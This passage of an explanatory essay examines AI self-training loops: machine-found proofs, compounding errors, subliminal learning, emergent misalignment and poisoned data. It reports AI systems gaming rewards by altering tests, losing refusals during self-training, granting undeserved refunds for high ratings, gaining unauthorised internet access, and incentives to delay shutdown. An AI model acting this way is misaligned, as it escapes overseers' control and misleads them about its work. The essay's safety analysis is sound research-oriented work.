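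On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a turning needle can sweep out. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on the speed of algorithms. OpenAI published the model's output for both. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous theory. This is one part of another Millennium problem. The other part is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the theory predicts no massless particles.

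OpenAI gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. On 10 November, the committee accepted the result after confirming that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

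Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this is the wrong theorem. The official description of the problem accepts a weak kind of existence proof only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Woit says OpenAI has proved existence only in this weak sense. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, sits on the committee that accepted the result, so the experts evidently disagree. Lean can't settle this, because both sides could accept every line of the proof and still disagree about whether it solves the problem.

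### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Schaul had used this conjecture as his example of what a closed system might one day prove. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no conventional paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several Lean checkers on it and confirmed every step. The hypothesis is short and familiar to mathematicians, so its formal statement is less likely to contain an unnoticed mistake than that of the Yang–Mills problem.

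A formal version makes a proof much faster to check, as a rival proof shows. Other mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with them months earlier.

Alpöge's work involved a mathematician and a model that had learned from human text, so it was not a sealed system like Schaul's. The work also doesn't establish whether training on self-generated proofs made the result possible.

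### When the check is an experiment

A computer can do most of the checking in mathematics and programming, but empirical science requires experiments. In research on language model architectures, meaning the arrangement of calculations inside the network, those experiments also run on computers. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, a system whose agents invent new architectures.

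One agent consults a library of 297 papers and proposes changing an earlier design or combining two. Another agent criticises and scores the proposal. If the score is high enough, other agents write the code, and automatic tests reject designs that do not run or cannot learn. Genesys then trains small models with the surviving designs and measures how well they perform. To save computing power, it tests many designs at 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million.

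Genesys produced 1,162 designs and fully tested 1,062 of them. The best outperformed comparable models of established types on six of nine common tests. But choosing the best of so many candidates exaggerates its quality. If all 1,062 designs were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of one point, the top score would still be about three points above average. Retesting promising designs at larger sizes reduces this problem, but a design that works at 350 million parameters may fail at a thousand times that size.

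A proof that Lean accepts after a million failed attempts is as valid as one that works the first time, so a system can search for proofs as widely as its computing power allows. But when candidates are tested by experiment, each extra one is another chance for a false success.

Computer experiments are still an easy case, because physical measurements are much slower. A loop that depended on physical measurements could run only as fast as the laboratory made them, however quickly the model produced ideas.

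### Which cases complete the loop

| Case | Who posed the problem | Who produced the answer | What checked it | Training on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, main training | People; Gemini translated the problems | AlphaProof | Lean | Yes |
| AlphaProof, variants | People set the target; Gemini wrote the variants | AlphaProof | Lean | Yes, in a copy of the network |
| AlphaEvolve | People, who also defined the score | Gemini models | An evaluation program | No |
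| Genesys | People set the goal; agents proposed designs | Agents | Training runs of small models | No |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians; OpenAI staff selected it | Agents, with steering by staff | Lean, for a proof that differs from the paper | Undisclosed |
| 722 manuscripts | OpenAI supplied about 4,000 problems | An internal model | Lean for many; experts are still reviewing the rest | Undisclosed |
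| Yang–Mills existence | Mathematicians and physicists | An internal model | Lean and five physicists | Undisclosed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Alpöge with Claude | Several Lean checkers | Unknown |

Only AlphaProof is publicly known to complete the whole loop, but its published results are on competition problems that people had already solved. AlphaEvolve and Genesys show that models can find new results by search, without changing their weights. If OpenAI's results hold up, they show the same for much harder problems, but not how the model became able to solve them. Training on self-generated proofs may have been important, since it is now common, but OpenAI has not said so. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a model discovered something new, trained on it and used what it learned to make the next discovery.

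People also supplied the original problem or goal in every case. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish two tasks that keep people involved in AI research: checking results and choosing what is worth investigating. A better checker helps only with the first, since a proof checker such as Lean would accept any valid proof, whether or not the theorem is important.

### Discovery or recombination

Some claimed discoveries have turned out to be literature searches. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found ten existing papers that contained the solutions, according to an anonymous briefing, *AI and Math State of the Art*. This was useful but produced no new mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the executive's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

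New theorems built from old ideas are harder to classify. In one result by GPT-6 Astra, the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American attributed such successes to the model's patience in fitting pieces together rather than to a profound intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, gave a more favorable assessment, calling the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

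The larger results also have clear human origins. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban worked out in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the physicist who wrote the official problem description with Jaffe, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but thinks ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. On this view, the models mainly supply labour that mathematics was short of.

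Others put more weight on the outcome. Quanta Magazine judged the Navier–Stokes result, if it survives scrutiny, to be by far the most important proof an AI model had found by then. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and they often admire a proof for joining ideas that nobody had thought to join. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields.

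The two sides are partly answering different questions. "Recombination" describes how a model reached a theorem, while "discovery" can mean that nobody knew the theorem was true. By that standard, a valid proof built from two old papers is a discovery, because it deduces a new consequence rather than only rearranging known facts. Such a proof is also enough for the self-training loop, since a later model can train on a checked theorem however it was found, even if no person understands the proof.

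The more important disagreement is over how far recombination can go. Witten believes the mass gap has no body of earlier work comparable to Balaban's, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, the claim that models only complete what people have nearly finished would be much harder to defend. The Riemann proof could provide similar evidence, but mathematicians expect to need months to identify the ideas in its 17 million lines.

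## Errors and hidden traits that pass into the next model

If Lean has checked a theorem, a later model can build on it without inheriting a mistake. Most facts can't be checked this way, so a model that generates its own training data may store a false one and then draw conclusions from it. Training on generated text can also pass on a preference or habit that no reader would notice in the text.

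### How false facts multiply

Suppose a store starts with true facts only, and a model adds new entries in layers, inferring each one from two entries in the layer below. The model gets 4% of its inferences wrong, and a false premise always spoils the conclusion. An entry is then true only if its inference is sound and both premises are true, so the share of true entries at depth n is

tₙ = 0.96 × (tₙ₋₁)² = 0.96^(2ⁿ − 1)

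The share of false entries is 4% at depth one, 11.5% at depth two, 25% at depth three and 46% at depth four. An entry at depth four depends on 15 inferences, and a mistake in any of them spoils it. (A real store would do somewhat better, because entries often share premises and a false premise occasionally leads to a true conclusion.)

How much a checker helps depends on what it checks. The table compares two checkers that each catch 90% of the errors they look for and wrongly reject nothing. One checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, while the other tests the conclusion against outside evidence, such as an experiment.

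| Depth | False entries with no checker | With a checker of inferences | With a checker of conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 46% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 99% | 41% | 0.5% |

Checking only the inferences delays the buildup of errors by about three layers but doesn't prevent it, because a valid inference from a false premise still passes. Checking the conclusions does prevent it. The proof assistant Lean also checks only inferences, but it catches practically every faulty one and starts from axioms.

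Both calculations assume that the checker's misses are random. But a model that checks its own entries tends to miss errors it has learned as facts. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will accept an entry that puts the Australian parliament in Sydney, and may reject a correct one that puts it in Canberra. Training on the accepted entries then reinforces the error. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) warns that a loop can keep fluent, confident errors while discarding uncertain answers that would have taught the model more.

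Quintin Pope described a similar effect for biases in an early research agenda on AI systems that improve their own training data. In his example, a model cleans up its training text by deleting passages it finds implausible, and a slight prejudice against some group affects its choices. If the two kinds of passage were equally common at first, and the model deleted 10% of the favourable passages about the group in each round but only 5% of the hostile ones, favourable passages would make up 37% of the total after ten rounds. The shift would be faster if each new model also became more prejudiced by learning from the altered text.

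### Subliminal learning

Someone who reads the text can at least find false facts and hostile passages. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, saying for example that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
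2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. They then ask this student to name its favourite animal.

A control student trains on lists from the same model without the owl prompt. Students trained on lists from the owl-prompted teacher name owls more often than the control student, although those lists contain only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency to misbehave instead of a favourite animal.

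Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on open models because the OpenAI fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had mainly used is no longer available. They trained each student on 10,000 answers, confirmed the general result for animals in Qwen2.5-7B, and found a stronger effect for politicians. A control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher was prompted to love Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

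The number lists contained almost no sign of the teacher's preference. A simple statistical classifier scored 0.53 at distinguishing the lists of a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A filter that looks for suspicious numbers would therefore have little to detect.

The effect varied by trait, task and model. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect with any trait or task. Single-digit numbers produced a stronger effect than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because single digits leave the teacher less room for variation.

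### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its tendency to answer "owl" is 3a + b, and the number it writes depends on a + 2b. The transfer then takes three steps:

1. One training step towards "owl" raises the teacher's a by 3 units and b by 1, which shifts its number output by 3 + 2 = 5.
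2. A student that starts from the same weights learns to match this shift. Its training step changes a and b in proportion to their effect on the number, so it raises a by 5 units and b by 10, times some small step size.
3. The student's tendency to answer "owl" therefore rises by 3 × 5 + 10 = 25, times the same step size.

In general, let g be the list of how strongly each weight affects the answer "owl", and h the same for the number output. The student's tendency to answer "owl" changes in proportion to

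(g · h)²

When the teacher and student start from the same weights, the product is a square and cannot be negative, so matching the numbers never makes the student less likely to say "owl". If the student started from different weights, the teacher's g · h would multiply a different g · h, and the product could just as well be negative, so the two models need to share a base model.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend this reasoning to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student copies only the teacher's extra outputs, and only on images of random noise. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, it still learns to recognise digits far better than chance, without ever seeing one. Random noise works better than real images,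 and the researchers attribute this to noise exciting all parts of the network.

The guarantee covers only small steps near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not necessarily hold for a long training run, in which the teacher may move far from where both models began. The students that came to dislike elephants show that transfer can fail or reverse in practice.

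*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account for language models. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in a nearly constant direction. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations changes the model's behaviour much as the prompt would. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. When the direction was added to a model without the prompt, its lists passed on the trait.

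This also explains why students did not learn some preferences. In Qwen, directly adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the model favour those animals, and students did not learn these preferences from number lists either.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a setting called the rank. Preferences passed on best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not pass on when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

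How often the trait appears also depends on the system prompt. One student was trained on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. In testing, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with a prompt that identified it as Qwen.

Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may be too strong. The small networks that Li, Ying and colleagues analyse do not use LoRA, and OpenAI has not disclosed how the service behind Cloud and colleagues' strongest results trained its models. But evidence from open language models suggests that a developer who trains all of a model's weights may see little of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models and transfer between different models to future work.

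Self-generated data meets the condition of a shared base model by design. If developers continue training the model that wrote the data, that model already has any traits the data could pass on. Hidden transmission through the data matters when developers return to an earlier copy, perhaps to undo an unwanted change, and train it on data that the changed model wrote.

When a model is told to play a role while writing data, some of that role could also pass into the next model, even if the data never mentions it. Most of the teachers in these experiments were ordinary models with a short system prompt, and a loop uses similar prompts to make a model act as a severe critic or a wildly inventive researcher. Most tests so far concern favourite animals, though, so it is unclear how strongly such roles would transfer.

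### Narrow training with broad effects

A trait can also spread from what the data openly contains. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that they also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues later found it across several model families, sizes and training settings. The same mechanism can have harmless results. Some models trained on bird names from a past century answered other questions as if they lived in that century.

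A self-training loop could produce insecure code by accident, since a program with a security hole may pass every test. But Betley and colleagues trained models on deliberately insecure examples, so their result doesn't show that a few accidental security holes among thousands of secure programs would have the same effect.

Reward hacking is a more likely route, because the loop itself can produce it. A model hacks a reward when it scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture, for example by altering a test instead of repairing the program. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) connects such cheating during reinforcement learning with misconduct elsewhere. Developers do not have to supply examples of misconduct, since the model finds the cheat itself and the reward reinforces it.

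One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to be dishonest in general. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that reward-hacking models were more misaligned than others on most evaluations, especially if they had trained without inoculation prompting. Fine-tuning models on generated documents to give the same protection worked less well. Reward-hacking models fine-tuned this way scored as more misaligned than the prompted ones on all ten evaluations.

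A model can pass tests after such a repair and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that the model behaves well in ordinary tests and badly when a trigger appears. The wolf preference similarly appeared under only one system prompt.

### Safety before and after self-training

In their Absolute Zero experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on problems it had set itself. During training, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked others to investigate.

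One such output shows very little. Zhao and colleagues say that worrying passages appeared occasionally, but they print only one example and don't report how often such passages appeared before or after training. If the model already wrote something similar once in 10,000 answers before training, a run with 100,000 answers would contain about ten cases even if self-play had no effect. The sentence also doesn't show that the model pursued such an aim.

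In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran standard safety tests on models before and after self-training. The models included 7B and 14B Absolute Zero versions of Qwen2.5 and a 70B Llama model trained on planning tasks in model-generated environments. All of them became less safe. In a separate run of Absolute Zero, the researchers tested two 7B models every 10 steps for 200 steps and found that safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing openly harmful.

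They also tested SEAgent, a system that operates a computer and trains on tasks it generates itself, making them harder as it improves. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Safety can decline without any change to the weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from its earlier software repairs, then received these summaries in its prompt. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, a system optimised the steps a model followed to solve programming problems. In the resulting procedure, which looked harmless, the model made three attempts and then chose among them. The last step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful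 request was often the most dangerous.

The table shows the results of the researchers' three attempts to repair the damage. In order, they tried a short round of safety training, an instruction to treat stored memories only as references, and an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
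| Stored experience (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Sequence of steps (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the repairs restored the original level, although all of them were simple first attempts.

Two studies from 2026 also found that safety declined during self-improvement. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed safety-trained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models through 500 steps of self-training with either Absolute Zero or another method. The models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests at first, but their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) studied self-improving systems cut off from outside input. As the systems developed, attacks designed to get around their safety training succeeded more often, and their truthfulness scores fell.

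*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) looked at individual cases in which stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Even harmless experience could do this, because it consisted mostly of instructions for completing tasks, and these could override the model's caution in a sensitive situation.

These studies agree, which is good evidence that self-training can weaken refusals. They are weaker evidence that self-generated data is the cause, because further training on human-written problems might weaken refusals too. To test this, researchers would have to train copies of one model on human-written and self-written problems for the same number of steps and compare how often they refuse. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* calls the decline an inherent risk of unconstrained self-training, but tests of two methods on three models are too few to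 support such a general claim.

### Deliberately poisoned data

The errors and traits described so far arise by accident, but an attacker can also plant text in training data to change a model's behaviour. In Pope's example, a user prompts a chatbot to express some opinion and then rates the answer highly. If the developer trains on rated conversations, the next version becomes more likely to express that opinion. Yu and colleagues list other points of entry, including the starting examples, the documents a system retrieves, and the model or program that scores its answers.

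A small amount of poisoned text can matter more in a loop than in ordinary training, because the loop may select for it. Suppose an attacker places 10 items in a store of a million, written so that the checker always accepts items like them. The checker accepts only 5% of other items. If the model reproduces each kind of item as often as it occurs in the training data, every round multiplies the odds of a poisoned item by 20. After four rounds, poisoned items make up more than 60% of the accepted data.

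How the share of poisoned items changes depends almost entirely on the checker. If the checker accepted them at the same rate as other items, their share would stay at one in 100,000. Yu and colleagues argue that repeated selection can amplify a small initial contamination, but they report no experiment measuring how few poisoned items are enough.

### Defences and the evidence for them

Provenance records let developers trace the consequences of an error. In the store described at the start, each entry is a premise for an average of two entries in the next layer. If an entry at depth one turns out to be false, about 14 entries up to depth four depend on it (2 + 4 + 8), and developers can find them all if the record is complete. Deleting these entries does not remove what the model has already learned from them, so developers also need copies of the model saved before it trained on them.

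Yu and colleagues propose a system of this kind but have not tested it. It would require a verifiable origin for every item, look for unusual patterns in the records, and restore a safe copy of the model after an attack. To guard against tampering with the scoring, it would also rescore random samples and hold back a batch if the new scores differed too much. Provenance records show which model wrote the data and under which prompt, but they cannot reveal a subliminal trait.

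Outside data can correct errors in the loop. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on their own output with matching models trained on real text. After five generations, the self-trained models' perplexity on real text was 2.13 times as high at 160 million parameters and 1.46 times as high at 2 billion. The study compared all-generated with all-real data, so it doesn't show how well a mixture would work. The experiments on model collapse show that keeping the original text in the training data limits the loss of accuracy, but they didn't test whether it also dilutes a hidden preference or preserves refusals.

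Outside examples can at least widen the range of what a model writes. Yu and colleagues had models generate 1,000 questions each and estimated the number of distinct types. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the most variety, with about 12 types. Access to a whole set of human-written questions raised the estimate to 29.

Generating the data with a different base model should block most subliminal transfer. In tests by Blank and colleagues, adding a trait's steering vector to a model helped it predict lists that the same model had written under the matching prompt, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured prediction and did not train a student on the other model's data. The vectors did help two versions of OLMo predict each other's lists, so a closely related model would not be a safe choice.

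This defence means giving up self-generation and the hope of using it to improve a model that no other model can match. It also doesn't remove faults that are visible in the text, such as false statements. Another model can write false statements too, and if it learned from the same web pages, it may share the same misconceptions.

Simpler changes to the data can also destroy a hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each answer or paraphrasing the text was enough in earlier experiments. But shuffling would ruin a proof or a program, and a paraphrase written by a biased model may carry a trait of its own. Another method excludes from training the few tokens where a biased teacher and an unbiased model would choose differently. This stopped the trait from passing to the next model in experiments by Schrodi and colleagues,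 but developers running a real training loop may not have an unbiased model for comparison.

Developers can test for traits after each round without knowing how a trait got in, but the choice of tests matters. They need to test with the system prompt from training as well as others, or they could miss a preference as strong as the one for wolves. They also need to test for traits other than the one they suspect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how 30 traits affected one another and found that related traits tended to form the same clusters across models and kinds of data.

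Pope suggested a way to find changes that nobody thought to test for. Developers would collect text from the model before and after training, group it by content, and have another model label each group. If 90% of the passages in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the trained model, training has probably made it more positive about geese. The method relies on the labelling model to identify unusual behaviour, and it can find only behaviour that appears in the samples.

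How often developers need to test a model depends on how quickly its behaviour can change. Shao and colleagues measured a gradual decline during self-training, so a test every 10 steps would have given developers time to stop the training. But in a simulated customer-service experiment, an agent that learned from stored conversations behaved steadily until about round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed.

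## Faulty rewards, hazardous findings and oversight of the loop

The customer-service agent that learned to hand out refunds was learning from accurate records. Customers had given the high ratings, so a search for false statements in the stored conversations would have found none. The fault was in the reward, which measured how pleased customers were rather than whether they deserved a refund. Even with accurate data, the loop may also produce findings that are true but dangerous, and it may produce more than people can review.

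### A reward without human judgement

*Generalising from Self-Produced Data* (Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing human judgement entirely from the loop. The model would instead try to raise a number with no upper limit, such as the disk space it occupies, the value of a trading account or the follower count of a social media account. Any strategy that raises the number would count as correct, and the model would train on it.

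They argue that human benchmarks contain errors and would mark a real discovery as a mistake, and that a language model can't establish truth by itself. For the second claim they rely on the logician Alfred Tarski. Suppose a language has its own truth predicate, so that True("p") is equivalent to p for every sentence p. If the language can also refer to its own sentences, it contains a sentence L that amounts to "L is not true", and

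True("L") ↔ L ↔ not True("L")

which is a contradiction. Anyone who defines truth for such a language must therefore do so in a richer one, a metalanguage. Alhajir and colleagues infer that a language model, which works on a single level, can call "1 + 1 = 328" improbable but never false. To get further, it has to test its ideas against reality, as Newton tested his theory against observations of the planets.

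Facts that need observation do require such tests, but not because of Tarski's theorem. The theorem shows that no formula in the language can pick out all the language's truths. Lean can still refute an individual falsehood such as 1 + 1 = 328 in one line. Disk space is not a metalanguage either, and a gain of 10 gigabytes shows only how much space a strategy gained.

Alhajir and colleagues substitute survival for truth. They adopt the principle that "fitness beats truth" in evolution and conclude that "a richer model is smarter than a poorer one". But a model can also get richer by luck. If 1,024 agents each stake everything they own on ten coin tosses in a row, on average one of them wins every toss and ends up 1,024 times as rich, without having learned anything. Similarly, a false rumour that attracts followers also survives, and the model trains on it.

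The system has three agents, which survey the computer system, plan how to gain space and write the code. New code first runs in an isolated test environment. Each attempt then becomes a training example that records the strategy, the code and the space gained. Early tests used GPT and Claude, and the full system uses Qwen 7B, which the system's developers can retrain and which seldom refuses such tasks. The paper reports no measurements. It doesn't give the amount of space gained or compare the model before and after retraining, so its hypothesis that data tested this way resists model collapse remains untested.

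### Why the number can be gamed

The proposal requires a number that the system can influence "but not control or game". Yet Alhajir and colleagues count any reward hack as legitimate unless it edits the number itself. They consider it a success if an agent buys followers or hacks its owner's other trading accounts, but a model learns nothing about the world from buying followers except where to buy them. The reward looks hard to game mainly because their definition of gaming excludes most ways of doing it.

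The one remaining prohibition is also fragile. A follower count is a record on a company's server, and free disk space is a figure reported by the operating system. A weak program can't alter either, but one that trains for many rounds on getting past computer restrictions may learn how. Schaul warns that internal feedback has to stay aligned with what the observer wants as the agent changes. Even the proposers in self-play, which had far less freedom, learned to earn their reward with cluttered theorems.

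AI safety researchers have long worried that systems with different goals would all seek money, computing power and access, because these help with almost any goal. With a limited goal, the incentive to acquire more soon weakens. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task, and its chance of success with r units of computing power is 1 − 2⁻ʳ. Going from one unit to two adds 0.25 to its expected reward, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.0005. If the reward is instead r, every extra unit adds a full point, however many the model already has.

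With such a reward, an early shutdown also lowers the model's total. If the model receives one unit a day and its operators stop it on day 10 of a planned 100, it misses 90 units. Training would therefore reinforce any strategy that happened to delay a shutdown, even if the model had no concept of self-preservation.

Alhajir and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the disk-space version "essentially a predatory operating system" and consider it too ungovernable to sell, so for commercial use they suggest rewarding trading profits or followers instead. That only changes which resource the model pursues. Containing models is already difficult without such a reward. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. A reward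 for occupying more machines would directly reinforce such behaviour.

A reward based on an outside standard can have a maximum. If a model predicts an alloy's melting point and loses points in proportion to (prediction − measurement)², its best possible score is zero, which it gets when its prediction matches the measurement. Once its predictions are accurate, more disk space or money can't improve its score, so the scoring no longer rewards expansion as such. The model could still gain by tampering with the thermometer, so people have to protect the measurement.

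### Working out what developers removed

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and they resisted relearning the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of that material. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

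In a self-training loop, a generator can restore a link that a filter has removed from every document by joining other stated relations into chains, as in EntiGraph's mathematical model. Suppose ten separate chains of harmless facts lead to the same dangerous conclusion, and a filter independently breaks each chain with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one chain survives is still about 65%. A stricter filter would break more chains but also remove more ordinary science.

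The tests in *Deep Ignorance* supplied the missing knowledge from outside, so they don't show how well filtering works against a loop that has to derive that knowledge itself. A loop can generate 300 million tokens quickly, but the text restores the knowledge only if the derivations are correct.

Software is the clearest case in which a model can deduce hazardous findings. A program's code determines its security flaws, so a model can deduce a flaw from the code and may be able to confirm it by running the program. In autumn 2026, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times reports that during this exercise the company found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody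 had yet recognised the problem as a security vulnerability, and no new version had been released. Removing descriptions of known attacks from the training data can't prevent a discovery like this, because no description of the attack existed. The discovery also helped defenders, since Brotli's developers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry depends on experiments, which a closed loop can't run. Practical laboratory skill is also hard to put into text. Anyone who relied on the loop's untested procedures would waste time and materials on those that were wrong.

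This limits the danger without removing it, because deduction can reduce the number of experiments needed. If one candidate in 1,000 works overall, but one in 20 works on a model's shortlist, the average number of tests needed to find a working candidate falls from 1,000 to 20. The protection also shrinks as laboratories become more automated and feed their results back into the loop.

Developers can filter again in every round, since the loop already checks each item before storing it. This would catch a dangerous conclusion that the model states openly, but it would be less likely to catch the intermediate steps, which may look harmless individually.

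### How much people can review

An adult who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads about 150,000 tokens daily. At that rate, it would take about 13 working years to read EntiGraph's 455 million tokens, and nearly 3,800 to read the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem.

People can read a random sample instead, which works well for common errors. If a reviewer reads 300 items and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, though that could still mean up to 10,000 mistakes in a store of a million items. Sampling is almost useless for finding rare problems. If an attacker has planted ten items in a store of a million, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

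Formal results need much less reading than informal arguments, because reviewers have to check only what the theorem states rather than judge every step. The dispute over the Yang–Mills proof shows that even checking the statement can be hard.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) examine what this means for research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically wrong about them. The paper's main example of a hard-to-supervise task is assessing overall whether the next model is safe enough to use.

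A major concern is that training models to win human approval can make the flaws that remain harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose 10% of a model's arguments are flawed. Half of the flaws are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other half are subtle, and reviewers catch 10%. If the model trains only on approved arguments, the share with flaws falls from 10% to about 5%, but 90% of the remaining flaws are subtle. Reviewers who used to catch half of all flaws will then catch only 18%.

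Bowkis and colleagues give several further reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than those in human research:

- Unfamiliar mistakes: a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so reviewers may not look for it.
- Shared origins: agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors.
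- Volume: a safety assessment that rests on thousands of AI-written studies can contain connections between them that nobody notices.
- Arguments beyond human understanding: if people can't follow a proposed solution, they can't find the mistake in it.

Shared errors can ruin an assessment even if each study is careful. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in one case in 100,000. If there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption, all five are wrong in at least one case in 20.

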